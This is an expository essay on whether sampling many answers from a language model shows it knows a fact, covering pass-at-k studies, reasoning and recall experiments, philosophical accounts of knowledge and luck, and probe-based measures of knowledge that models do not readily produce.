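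This kind of guessing can't easily explain the codes that were right at least 10 percent of the time, because a code with a 2 percent chance of being right on each try reaches that level in only about 0.3 percent of runs. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi could check for guessing directly with the samples they already have. If the code for ataxia appears about as often in the answers for other terms as in the answers for ataxia, the correct answer is a lucky guess.

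Faster learning does not prove that the model had stored the correct code. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that code, and greedy decoding gives it once it is the most probable. A code that starts at 2 percent is closer to that point than one that starts at one in 10,000, wherever the 2 percent comes from. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi offer a similar explanation, which they call somewhat speculative. The experiment shows that one success in 50 samples reflects a real difference in p, but that difference could come from a clue in the wording of a term instead of a stored fact.

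### Facts left out of the training

A second experiment in the same study is better evidence because it looked at facts that the model was not trained on. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi took 800 terms from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, and fine-tuned the model on 400 of them. They set aside 21 of the other 400 because greedy decoding was already right for those. During training, the model began to give the right code for 22 of the remaining 379 (5.8 percent). Nearly all of the 22 were among the 40 or so terms that had at least one correct sample beforehand. The hazard ratio was 13.67, but the small numbers make it very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 4.39 to 42.59.

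The model never saw these codes during fine-tuning, so the training must have made associations it already had easier to produce. But some of the gains may be temporary, because a term counted as soon as one greedy answer was right, even if later answers were wrong. The model gave 43 Gene Ontology codes correctly at the start, including 22 in the training half, but got 24 of those 43 wrong at some point. If the correct code is already near the top of the model's ranking, small parameter changes can move it into or out of first place.

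The results fit the SliCK study, where fine-tuning on other facts rarely turned a WeaklyKnown fact into the model's usual answer. A rare correct answer therefore predicts that a model will learn the fact easily if trained on it, but not that ordinary users will get the fact without such training.

Both experiments used one small model and one set of training settings. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi stress that latent knowledge depends on both the model and the term, so a larger model would have its own set of half-known codes. They also left out terms that never appear in curated annotations, about 40 percent of the Human Phenotype Ontology and 54 percent of the Gene Ontology. Codes are also unusual facts because a model can rarely work out their digits from anything else it knows.

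### Checking the training data

Another way to check whether a model could have stored a fact is to look for it in the training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They wrote four-option questions from passages in the training data and compared the results with those on questions about events after March 25, 2025, which the models could not have seen.

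The models correctly answered 70 to 83 percent of the four-option questions from the training data, depending on the model's size and the type of text. Even when the subject's name appeared exactly once in the searched data, the smallest model was right 54 percent of the time and the largest 68 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance. A model can therefore retain something from a single mention. But picking an option is easier than producing the answer, and the search for exact names misses paraphrases.

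On the later events, the models were right 33 to 44 percent of the time, which is also above chance. Ye and colleagues had tried to remove every question the models could answer by asking each one in open form 11 times per model and dropping it if any of the three models was ever right. The remaining accuracy must come mostly from plausible guesses or inference, since the events happened after the training data ended.

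Researchers could also use questions about events after a model's training cutoff to measure how often the any-of-k criterion passes facts the model hasn't stored. They would draw k open-ended answers to each question, without filtering the questions first. Some passes would still reflect older knowledge, for example if the answer is a person who already held the same office before the cutoff. The remaining passes would give a false-pass rate for that model and k. The answers would need to be about as hard to guess as those in the main test.

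### Pass-at-k as a capability boundary

Training and reasoning can raise a model's accuracy by making correct answers more frequent on questions it already got right sometimes, or by producing correct answers to questions it almost never got right. A curve of coverage against k can distinguish these two effects, which accuracy on one sample can't do.

Suppose a model has p = 0.2 on 50 questions and p = 0 on another 50. Raising p to 0.4 on the first 50 would double its accuracy, and so would raising p to 0.2 on the other 50 instead.

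| | Coverage at k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Known answers more frequent | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| New questions answered | 20% | 89% | 100% |

If a gain in pass-at-k shrinks as k grows, the change mostly made the model more often give correct answers it could already produce. If the gain remains at large k, the model now produces correct answers it would otherwise miss in that many samples.

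Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this method to study reinforcement learning, mainly in mathematics. They treated pass-at-k at large k as the boundary of what a model can solve. In one experiment, training raised the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on a set of difficult problems from 10.2 to 25.1 percent, but the share it solved at least once in 256 samples went from 69.1 to 68.3 percent. With three times as much training, accuracy rose to 28.3 percent and that share fell to 63.9 percent. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the original model solved 23 at least once. A version trained by another group solved 19, all of them among those 23.

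A likely reason is that this kind of training can only reward solutions that the model produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct sample gives the model nothing to learn from. Training on a stronger model's written solutions doesn't have this limit, and Yue and colleagues found that it raised coverage at every k they tested.

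The finding that the trained model's advantage disappears at large k is disputed, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand and found at least one valid solution for most of them, including 24 of 25 in a set of school-level problems. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that, on two sets of competition problems, the original model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. When a second model filtered out these solutions, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the original up to k = 1,024.

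The result can also depend on model size. Ye and colleagues compared OLMo 2 models with and without reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. For the largest model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 75.6 to 87.6 percent, but coverage at k = 8 only from 96.3 to 96.5 percent. For the smallest, it raised coverage at k = 8 from 69.1 to 94.3 percent. They conclude that reinforcement learning gives small models new reasoning ability. Eight samples are too few to show this, because the smallest model's coverage without reinforcement learning was still rising steeply at k = 8.

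### Factual recall with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues applied the same method to facts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. Since the parameters are the same in both modes and the models had no search tools, any gain from reasoning must come from stored knowledge, inference from it, or better guessing. They sampled 100 answers per question in each mode for 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from the four EntityQuestions relations whose answers are hardest to guess.

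Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both datasets. Unlike the gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics, these gains remained at k = 100 and often grew as k increased. Coverage nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. About 90 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning helped on these about as much as on the others, so the gains didn't come from breaking complicated questions into steps.

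To summarise each pair of curves in one number, Gekhman and colleagues take the relative gain in coverage at every k from 1 to N and average these gains with weights proportional to k:

Ω(N) = Σₖ k × [(coverage with reasoning − coverage without) / coverage without] / Σₖ k

With N = 100, the values of k from 71 to 100 carry half the weight, and single-sample accuracy carries 0.02 percent. In the example with 100 questions, Ω is 0.4 percent if known answers become more frequent and 100 percent if the model answers new questions. Because the gains are relative, the same increase in coverage produces a larger Ω when coverage starts low. A rise from 10 to 20 percent counts as a gain of 100 percent, while a rise from 40 to 50 percent counts as 25 percent. This may partly explain why Ω was higher for weaker models and for SimpleQA Verified, where coverage without reasoning was lower.

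Gekhman and colleagues describe the answers gained through reasoning as effectively unreachable without it, but this applies only to 100 samples. If reasoning raises the probability of a correct answer per sample from 0.01 percent to 2 percent, the chance of a pass at k = 100 rises from 1 percent to 87 percent. Without reasoning, 10,000 samples would still find the answer 63 percent of the time.

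The sampling settings may also have hidden some correct answers. Both Gemini models could have lost rare tokens if their settings truncated sampling, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used a top-p threshold of 0.95 with and without reasoning. Suppose it gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.96 and the correct one 0.02. Without reasoning, truncation always removes the correct answer. With reasoning, the probabilities vary between traces (the text the model writes before answering). If the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 after one trace in ten, truncation is unlikely to remove it there, and p is about 3 percent. Qwen3-32B used a top-p threshold of 0.8 without reasoning and 0.95 with it, so some of its large gain may come from the stricter truncation without reasoning. Repeating the test at temperature 1 without truncation would show how much.

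Reasoning could also raise coverage by making a model's guesses more varied. In one example from the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. A model that spreads 100 guesses over recent years would give the correct year at least once without knowing it. More variety doesn't explain the gains on the EntityQuestions relations as easily, because they have far more possible answers. It also probably wouldn't raise single-sample accuracy as much as reasoning did.

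### Filler text and recalled facts

To find out why reasoning helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with other text. Repeating "Let me think." to the length of the original trace raised accuracy on both datasets. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra computation that a longer text allows. On SimpleQA Verified, coverage improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined from 4,096 onwards, and filler never did as well as real reasoning.

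The content of the traces accounted for much of the remaining difference. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts in each trace and removed any that revealed the correct answer or the model's own answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts, either as part of the question with reasoning off or in place of the trace with reasoning on. Both worked better than meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as full reasoning.

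For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when answering directly. When given a list of the other kings from its own reasoning trace, it correctly named Birendra, with reasoning still turned off. A stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, so the lists helped even when they didn't contain the answer.

These results support the idea that a model can store a fact and rarely produce it when asked directly. They don't prove it for any particular fact, because the recalled facts may let the model infer an answer that it hasn't stored. The curves also average over questions, so they can't show whether the questions that a model rarely gets right without reasoning are the ones that it often gets right with reasoning. Comparing p for each question with and without reasoning would test this directly, much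 as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed each code through training.

Traces also give researchers something to check when a correct answer is rare. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash verify every extracted fact with web search, and compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that contained at least one error:

| | Final answer correct, all facts right | Final answer correct, at least one fact wrong |
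|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy between traces with correct facts and traces with false ones. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, the difference was smaller but still there. They also estimated that keeping only traces with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions.

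A rare correct answer is more credible if it follows accurate statements about the subject. But false ones don't show that the answer was a guess, since about a quarter to a third of the traces with errors still ended in the right answer.

### Whether a reasoning trace is one attempt

Gekhman and colleagues note that the traces often list candidate answers, so it is unclear whether a trace that considers ten names should count as one attempt or ten. If each candidate is an independent draw with a 2 percent chance of being correct, a list of ten contains the right answer 18 percent of the time. A model that then picks a candidate at random is right only 2 percent of the time, the same as without the list. It can do better only if it has some information about the question that helps it tell which candidates are more likely to be right.

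A reasoning trace should count as one attempt if it ends in a single final answer, because listing candidates along the way doesn't earn credit by itself. To guard against final answers that are lists, Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, have a second model extract one answer from each response before they compare it with the reference. Under this rule, reasoning still raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 45.2 to 60.1 percent on trivia questions and from 24.6 to 30.7 percent on questions that people had typed into Google.

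Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning to train the same model on trivia questions, which raised its accuracy on other trivia questions to 70.0 percent. On SimpleQA, where the facts are more obscure, accuracy rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Better reasoning may therefore help less with the rarely produced facts that the any-of-k criterion is meant to find.

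Comparing coverage at the same k favors reasoning over direct sampling, because a single reasoning trace can consider several candidate answers. If each trace considers ten, 100 traces cover up to 1,000 candidates, while 100 direct answers cover only 100. If each direct answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being correct, 100 of them include a correct one about 10 percent of the time, and 1,000 do so about 63 percent of the time. To test whether reasoning reaches answers that direct sampling can't, researchers should therefore draw enough direct answers to roughly match either the number of candidates considered in the traces or the computation used to produce them.

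## Very large k and the difference between knowledge and luck

The any-of-k criterion sets no upper limit on k. As k grows, a fact can move from unknown to known but never back, because one correct answer is enough regardless of how many are wrong. With no limit on k, every model eventually counts as knowing every fact.

### The limit argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero.
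2. Without truncation, every finite string therefore has a probability above zero too, as a product of such probabilities.
3. If someone can write down the answer to a question, at least one finite string is correct, so the per-sample probability p is above zero.
4. If p is above zero, (1 − p)^k approaches zero as k grows, so pass-at-k approaches 1.
5. If k has no limit, a fact counts as known as soon as a correct answer appears, and by step 4 one almost certainly will.

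It follows that every model knows every fact that anyone can write down. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to events that happened after the training data ends and to an untrained network with random weights.

A model that keeps answering the question about the Volvo B58 will eventually say "Toyota" too, because that answer has a positive probability. If the evaluator's reference answer were "Toyota" by mistake, the same rule would credit the model with knowing that Toyota makes the bus. Nobody can know something false, so that verdict must be wrong. But the evidence for it is the same as the evidence for "Volvo": the answer appeared at least once.

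Real software doesn't quite satisfy the first two steps. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed probability of a token is exactly zero if its logit is more than about 104 below the highest one. A sampler that uses 32-bit random numbers may also never draw some tokens with probabilities below about one in four billion. Because of these limits, the conclusion doesn't follow for some facts, but what a model knows then depends on the number format, and switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic would give the same model new knowledge.

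The problem also arises at finite k. Each increase in k lowers the soft threshold on p, and the any-of-k criterion gives no reason to stop at one value rather than another.

### What the grader contributes

A person with 1,000 sampled answers still has to work out which one is right. If there are d distinct candidates, all equally likely, this takes log₂(d) bits of information. Each bit answers a yes/no question that halves the list, so 32 candidates take five bits. If other clues favour some candidates, the average is lower, so log₂(d) is an upper limit on the average. The grader gets this information from the reference answer, but under pass-at-k the result counts as the model's success.

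The same calculation shows how much the model contributed. If a question has m equally plausible answers, identifying the right one takes log₂(m) bits. A model that lists d candidates certain to include the right answer contributes log₂(m/d) bits, and the grader contributes the rest. The table applies this to the earlier example of a birthplace among 10,000 towns, 200 of them in Sweden.

| Candidates in the samples | Bits from the model | Bits from the grader |
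|---|---|---|
| Only the correct town | 13.3 | 0 |
| All 200 Swedish towns | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| All 10,000 towns | 0 | 13.3 |

More samples can add candidate answers but never remove any, so the grader's share in identifying the correct one can only grow with k. Once the list contains every plausible answer, the model has contributed nothing and is certain to pass. If k is large enough that every model is certain to pass, the test gives no information about any of them.

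How often the model gives each answer is also information, but it can be misleading. Suppose the 1,000 answers to the B58 question include 30 different companies. Picking one of the 30 companies at random gives Volvo 1 time in 30, while picking one of the 1,000 answers at random gives Volvo only 1 time in 83, so on this question it is better to ignore the frequencies.

### A random typist and a student who names every year

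A typist who presses keys at random on a keyboard with 26 letters, a space bar and a submit key will type "volvo" and submit it about once in 482 million tries, since that takes six correct key presses in a row. At k = 1 billion, the typist therefore has an 87 percent chance of meeting the any-of-k criterion for knowing who makes the B58. "Punta Gorda" takes 12 correct key presses and about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ tries on average, so the typist would meet the criterion for facts with short answers at much smaller k than for facts with long ones.

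The model in the B58 example gives "Volvo" about 5.8 million times as often as the typist does. This difference in p is real and needs an explanation, but a verdict at very large k does not show it, because both the model and the typist pass.

A student with no knowledge of English history can pass with far fewer attempts. Asked when Queen Elizabeth I died, the student gives a different year on each of 200 attempts, from 1501 to 1700, including the correct year, 1603. Few teachers would say that the student knew the date. The student would have given the same years, and passed, if the queen had died in 1610.

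A second student names only the years from 1601 to 1605. Narrowing 200 possible years to five provides 5.3 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the year, so the student clearly knows something about when Elizabeth died. It would be fair to say this student knows that she died in the first few years of the seventeenth century, since every answer supports that. Under the any-of-k criterion, however, both students get full credit for the exact year.

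### Radford's unconfident examinee

In *Knowledge: By Examples* (1966), the philosopher Colin Radford described a case that seems to support the any-of-k criterion. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) retells it. Jean, a student, is sure that he knows no English history. Asked for dates, including that of Queen Elizabeth's death, he gets many right, although he feels that he is guessing. Surprised by his success, he concludes that he knows some history after all. Radford thought Jean knew the date without believing it.

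Radford later wrote that Jean gets the answers right "not by fluke, but because he once learned them" (quoted in Rose and Schaffer 2012, *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*). The number of correct answers also matters, since someone only guessing would not get most of the dates right.

A defender of the any-of-k criterion could say that a model is like Jean, who seems to be guessing but has learned the fact. But Jean gives the right date the first time he is asked, and he does so on many questions. If he said 1603 once in 83 attempts and usually said 1588, his one success would be poor evidence that he had ever learned the date. An old school notebook with the date in his handwriting would be better evidence. For a model, the equivalent would be finding the fact in its training data or showing that it learns the fact unusually fast.

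Philosophers still disagree about whether Jean believes his answer. David Armstrong replied in 1969 that the case is not clear enough to test a theory of knowledge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel later tested a version of it on people at an American university. In their version, Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death, panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes "1603" as a guess. When 30 people were asked whether she knew the date, 87 percent said yes, compared with 37 percent of another 30 who were asked whether she believed it.

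Rose and Schaffer answer that Kate does believe it, in the sense that the information is available to her mind even though she isn't consciously endorsing it. Panic keeps the belief from showing, as packaging keeps a fragile glass from breaking. When they reworded the survey to make this sense of belief clear, people's answers fit the view that knowledge requires belief. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't take that requirement for granted.

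Both sides accept that Kate knows the date because the information is stored in her memory, and this is the more useful point for language models. Rose and Schaffer add that if the information were not stored, Radford would lose his reason for saying that she knows it. A model could likewise have a low p because the prompt hides a stored fact. But a single success in many attempts is weak evidence of storage, because an evaluator would expect the same from a guesser.

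*knowing that p without believing that p*, an online discussion of the survey, quotes Gilbert Ryle, who held that "know" describes a capacity to get things right, while "believe" describes a tendency. Even if knowing is a capacity, the single success that the any-of-k criterion requires isn't enough to show it, because ordinary capacities require more than that. A person who hits the bullseye once in 1,000 throws doesn't have the capacity to hit it, even though it is possible for them to do so.

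### Lucky guesses and true belief

Philosophers widely agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several who say so, including Marshall Swain and Keith Lehrer. But philosophers disagree about what a lucky guess lacks.

On the traditional analysis, to know something is to have a justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and confidently believes, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief is true but not justified, so he didn't know. But a justified belief can also be true by luck. Someone may see a mirage, conclude that there is water ahead, and then find real water under a rock at that spot. The belief was true and arguably justified, but most philosophers would deny that it was knowledge. Such cases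 are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963.

Crispin Sartwell defended a much weaker requirement, that knowledge is simply true belief. Fierro and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining Knowledge* that he can still exclude lucky guesses because he doesn't count a guess as a belief. This excludes a student who picks an option at random without believing it, but not William, who is confident. Aikin (2010) argues in *‘Knowledge Is True Belief’ Rebutted* that Sartwell's view conflicts with epistemic modesty. A modest person might say "I believe it, but I don't know it," which is odd if every true belief is knowledge.

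Even Sartwell's view gives little support to the any-of-k criterion, because that view requires a belief, and a model that usually answers "BMW" doesn't seem to believe that Volvo makes the B58.

Everyday uses of "know" can be less demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from John Hawthorne, in which someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The natural answer is the number of students who write "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Benchmark accuracy measures knowledge in much the same way. But each student gives only one answer, and a student who handed in a list of 50 capitals would not count as knowing the answer.

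Other theories replace justification with reliability and count a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Sampling doesn't meet this standard on the B58 question, because it produces a wrong answer about 99 percent of the time. Ernest Sosa similarly distinguishes accurate performances, which succeed, from apt ones, which succeed through competence. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that take the right action but give a wrong explanation for it. A correct sample is accurate by definition, but whether it is also apt depends on where it came from, which the grader's mark doesn't show.

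*Knowledge and "Knowledge"*, a 1957 essay, gives the example of someone who guesses the winners of horse races. One correct guess isn't knowledge, but if the guesses are almost always right, other people will become convinced that the person knows something. Their evidence is the high success rate, which the any-of-k criterion discards.

### Safety and nearby samples

Several philosophers have tried to exclude luck by asking what would have happened if things had been slightly different. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that the person wouldn't believe the claim if it were false. The student who names every year fails this test, because the list would include 1603 no matter when Elizabeth died. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a general requirement, partly because it implies that people know they have hands but don't know that a demon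 isn't deceiving them about having hands.

Sosa proposed safety instead. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible worlds where the person holds it, meaning it couldn't easily have been false. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) notes that Timothy Williamson treats safety as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

The formal definition is too easy to meet if it applies only to the correct answer. Volvo makes the B58 in every nearby world, so the model's belief that it does is true in every nearby world where the model holds it. If the random typist believed "Volvo" after typing it, that belief would be safe for the same reason. For sampled answers, the definition has to cover the whole question and require that the same method could not easily have given a wrong answer to it. For a language model, the nearest alternatives are those in which only the random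 numbers differ. On the B58 question, about 988 of every 1,000 such alternatives lead to a wrong answer, so the correct one isn't safe.

Taken literally, this version is too strict. At temperature 1 without truncation, a model that gives the correct answer with 99.9 percent probability could still have given a wrong one if the random numbers had been different. If all such wrong answers count as nearby possibilities, the model doesn't know any facts. The any-of-k criterion with no limit on k is too lenient, since it implies that the model knows every fact.

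Treating very improbable samples as distant could avoid this, but someone would have to decide how improbable they must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "nearby" is vague and gives Juan Comesaña's example of a Halloween party. Judy gives every guest correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the host will move the party elsewhere. One guest almost comes dressed as a very realistic Michael, but changes his mind and gets correct directions. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, even though he could easily have been misled. A defender of safety can reply that the costume scenario isn't close enough to matter. With a language model, the distance is at least measurable, but setting a limit on it means choosing a threshold for p.

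David Lewis's theory of knowledge leads to a similar verdict on the B58. According to *Knowledge, belief, and Anton's Syndrome*, Lewis held that a person knows something if their evidence rules out every relevant alternative, and that an alternative is relevant if the person gives it more than a negligible probability. The model gives BMW a far higher probability than that, so BMW is relevant, and nothing in the model's answers suggests that it can rule BMW out.

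### Whether a sample expresses a belief

Most of these theories are about beliefs, so applying them to a language model requires a way to decide what it believes. Fierro and colleagues review five philosophical definitions of knowledge and write a version of each for language models. In their version of the true-belief definition, a model believes a claim if its confidence in the claim is high compared with the alternatives. They don't use the raw probability of the sentence, because most models could give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

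They also define a stronger kind of belief, which also requires the model to believe what follows from the claim and to have beliefs that are consistent with one another. Both conditions create problems for the any-of-k criterion. If one sample in 1,000 were enough to show a belief, the model would believe both that the B58 comes from Volvo and that it comes from BMW. Someone who believes that Volvo is the only maker should also believe that BMW isn't one.

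Comparing the answer with its alternatives can also credit a model with a belief when p is low. Suppose a model declines to answer 97 percent of the time and says "Volvo" the other 3 percent. Its p is only 0.03, but "Volvo" is clearly its preferred answer because it never names another company. With 100 samples, the any-of-k criterion would count the fact as known 95 percent of the time, and that verdict seems right. Another model might give the correct answer 40 percent of the time and a wrong one 45 percent of the time, so it doesn't clearly believe the correct answer even though its p is far higher.

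A sampled answer also plays a different role from a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it has benefits. A false sample need not be defective in this way, because a correctly working sampler draws answers in proportion to their probability, whether or not they are true. The whole distribution may therefore show what the model believes better than any single answer does.

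The same paper distinguishes a model's own knowledge from what people can learn by using it. A model's internal states may store information without being knowledge, and a person may still learn something from the model. If only one answer in 1,000 is correct, it is doubtful that even the user gains knowledge, since they can't identify the correct answer without already knowing it.

Measuring confidence doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats confidence as a sign of belief and studies how evidence changes it. Models were confident and accurate when the evidence was correct, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy. If irrelevant text can change a model's confidence, a belief measured under one prompt may not appear under another. Philosophers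 also usually expect belief to involve more than confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes full belief as closer to a commitment, and a single sample provides little evidence of commitment, especially if the next one contradicts it.

### Four ways to repair the criterion

Fixing k at a practical budget, such as 1,000 samples, avoids the limit argument. The random typist then fails almost every question, and the test matches how researchers work. But the budget depends on the researcher's money and computers. If sampling became ten times cheaper and researchers raised k to match, the unchanged model would appear to know more. A fixed budget also doesn't help when there are few possible answers, because the student who names every year needs only 200 attempts.

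Requiring p to exceed a guessing baseline excludes the student and the typist, since neither does better than chance, and it removes k from the definition. However, exceeding the baseline shows only that the model has some information about the subject. If there are 1,000 equally plausible manufacturers, the baseline for the B58 is 0.1 percent. A p of 1.2 percent is 12 times that, but the model still names BMW 63 times as often as Volvo.

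Small differences from the baseline are also hard to measure. If the baseline is 0.1 percent and p is 0.2 percent, a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect the difference only about 14 percent of the time with 1,000 samples, and about 84 percent of the time with 10,000. The number of samples therefore still affects which facts count as known.

Another option is to make the model pick the correct sample itself. The grader would no longer provide the log₂(d) bits, and the student who names every year would have to choose one. But if the model picks its most common answer, it will choose BMW, and the test only measures its usual answer. If it judges the candidates separately, the test measures recognition instead of recall, and the researcher could supply the candidates without any sampling. The model could also choose correctly by luck, so the researcher would have to repeat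 the choice and decide how often it must be right, which brings back the original problem. Kate might also fail, even though most people in the survey said she knew the date, because in her panic she couldn't tell that 1603 was more than a guess.

The last option is to drop the yes/no verdict and report p. A reader can use p to calculate pass-at-k for any k, while a verdict at one k gives only a rough idea of p. Reporting p also avoids treating two facts as different because the model happened to answer one correctly in a particular run. This option is the best of the four for comparing models under the same prompt and sampling settings.

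But we can't tell from p whether the model knows the fact, and some uses require an answer. A researcher studying how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model has to decide which facts are unknown. Even a very high probability might not be enough for knowledge. A person with one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 has a 99.99 percent chance of losing, but many philosophers deny that this person knows, before the draw, that the ticket will lose.

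A low p is also ambiguous. The model that usually declines to answer and the model that usually says "BMW" could have the same p for "Volvo", although only the first seems to believe that "Volvo" is correct. Reporting the probability of the most common wrong answer and the share of refusals would separate these two cases.

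## Facts a model recognises but does not produce in 1,000 samples

The any-of-k criterion can also be too strict. A model may give no correct answer in 1,000 samples and still hold information that, when someone supplies the right answer, separates it from the wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for such cases in three open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Each model answered about 1,700 questions from the four relations that are hard to guess, once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times at temperature 1. On 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct.

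### Scoring every candidate

For each question, the researchers collected every distinct answer the model had given and added the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64 percent of questions. They then scored each answer and measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct one scored higher. A model knows a fact perfectly if the correct answer scores higher in every pair.

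The result depends on how the candidates get their scores. Three of the methods use only the model's token probabilities:

- the probability of the answer string
- the same probability adjusted for length
- P(True), the probability that the model answers "correct" when it sees the question with a proposed answer and has to judge it

The fourth method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state (the numbers one of its layers computes for the question and answer) and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions. If the probe ranks answers better than every method based on token probabilities, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

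The probe did better for every model and relation. Its average relative advantage over the best alternative was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. A stricter count required that no sample was correct in any wording, that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent, and that the probe ranked every pair correctly. On average, 7.2 percent of questions met all three conditions, or about one in eight of those with no correct sample. The second condition excludes almost nothing, because a probability of 1 percent or higher is very unlikely after 1,000 samples without a correct answer.

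### The scores for the B58 question

Gemma gave only five different answers to the B58 question, and the researchers added "Volvo Buses".

| Candidate | Grade | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | correct | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | correct | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
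| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gets all eight pairs right, but its highest score is below 0.5. It would reject every candidate, including both correct ones, if it were used as a yes/no classifier.

This example shows how the scoring works, but it isn't one of the 7.2 percent, because Gemma did produce "Volvo", which counts as correct. Only the longer answer, "Volvo Buses", is missing from the samples, and the published scores give a rough estimate of its probability. The length-adjusted score is the nth root of a string's probability, where n is the number of tokens. The scores for "BMW Group" fit n = 3, presumably two words and an end marker. If "Volvo Buses" also has three tokens, its length-adjusted score of 0.001 implies a probability of about one in a billion.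 The samples alone could only show that the probability was below about one in 330. Gemma starts its answer with "Volvo" more than 1 percent of the time but almost never continues with "Buses".

### Choosing one answer from the samples

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether a better way of choosing among the 1,000 samples would raise accuracy.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
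|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Sample the probe scores highest | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Any correct sample (oracle) | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |
| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |

The accuracy of a single sample at temperature 1 is the average p, which is 8 points below the accuracy of greedy decoding. Gemma has the lowest average p but the highest oracle score, which means that it gives a few correct answers to each of many questions.

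Taking the most frequent answer in 1,000 samples gains less than a point over greedy decoding. The probe gains 2.5 points, a relative improvement of 12 percent, so the hidden states help somewhat to choose among answers the model has already given.

The oracle's accuracy, which is coverage at k = 1,000, is about 21 points higher than the probe's. So on about a fifth of all questions, the model gave a correct answer at least once but the probe scored a wrong one higher. The paper suggests that some of these correct answers were guesses. If the probe is a fair test of knowledge, the any-of-k criterion wrongly counts a fact as known far more often than it wrongly counts one as unknown.

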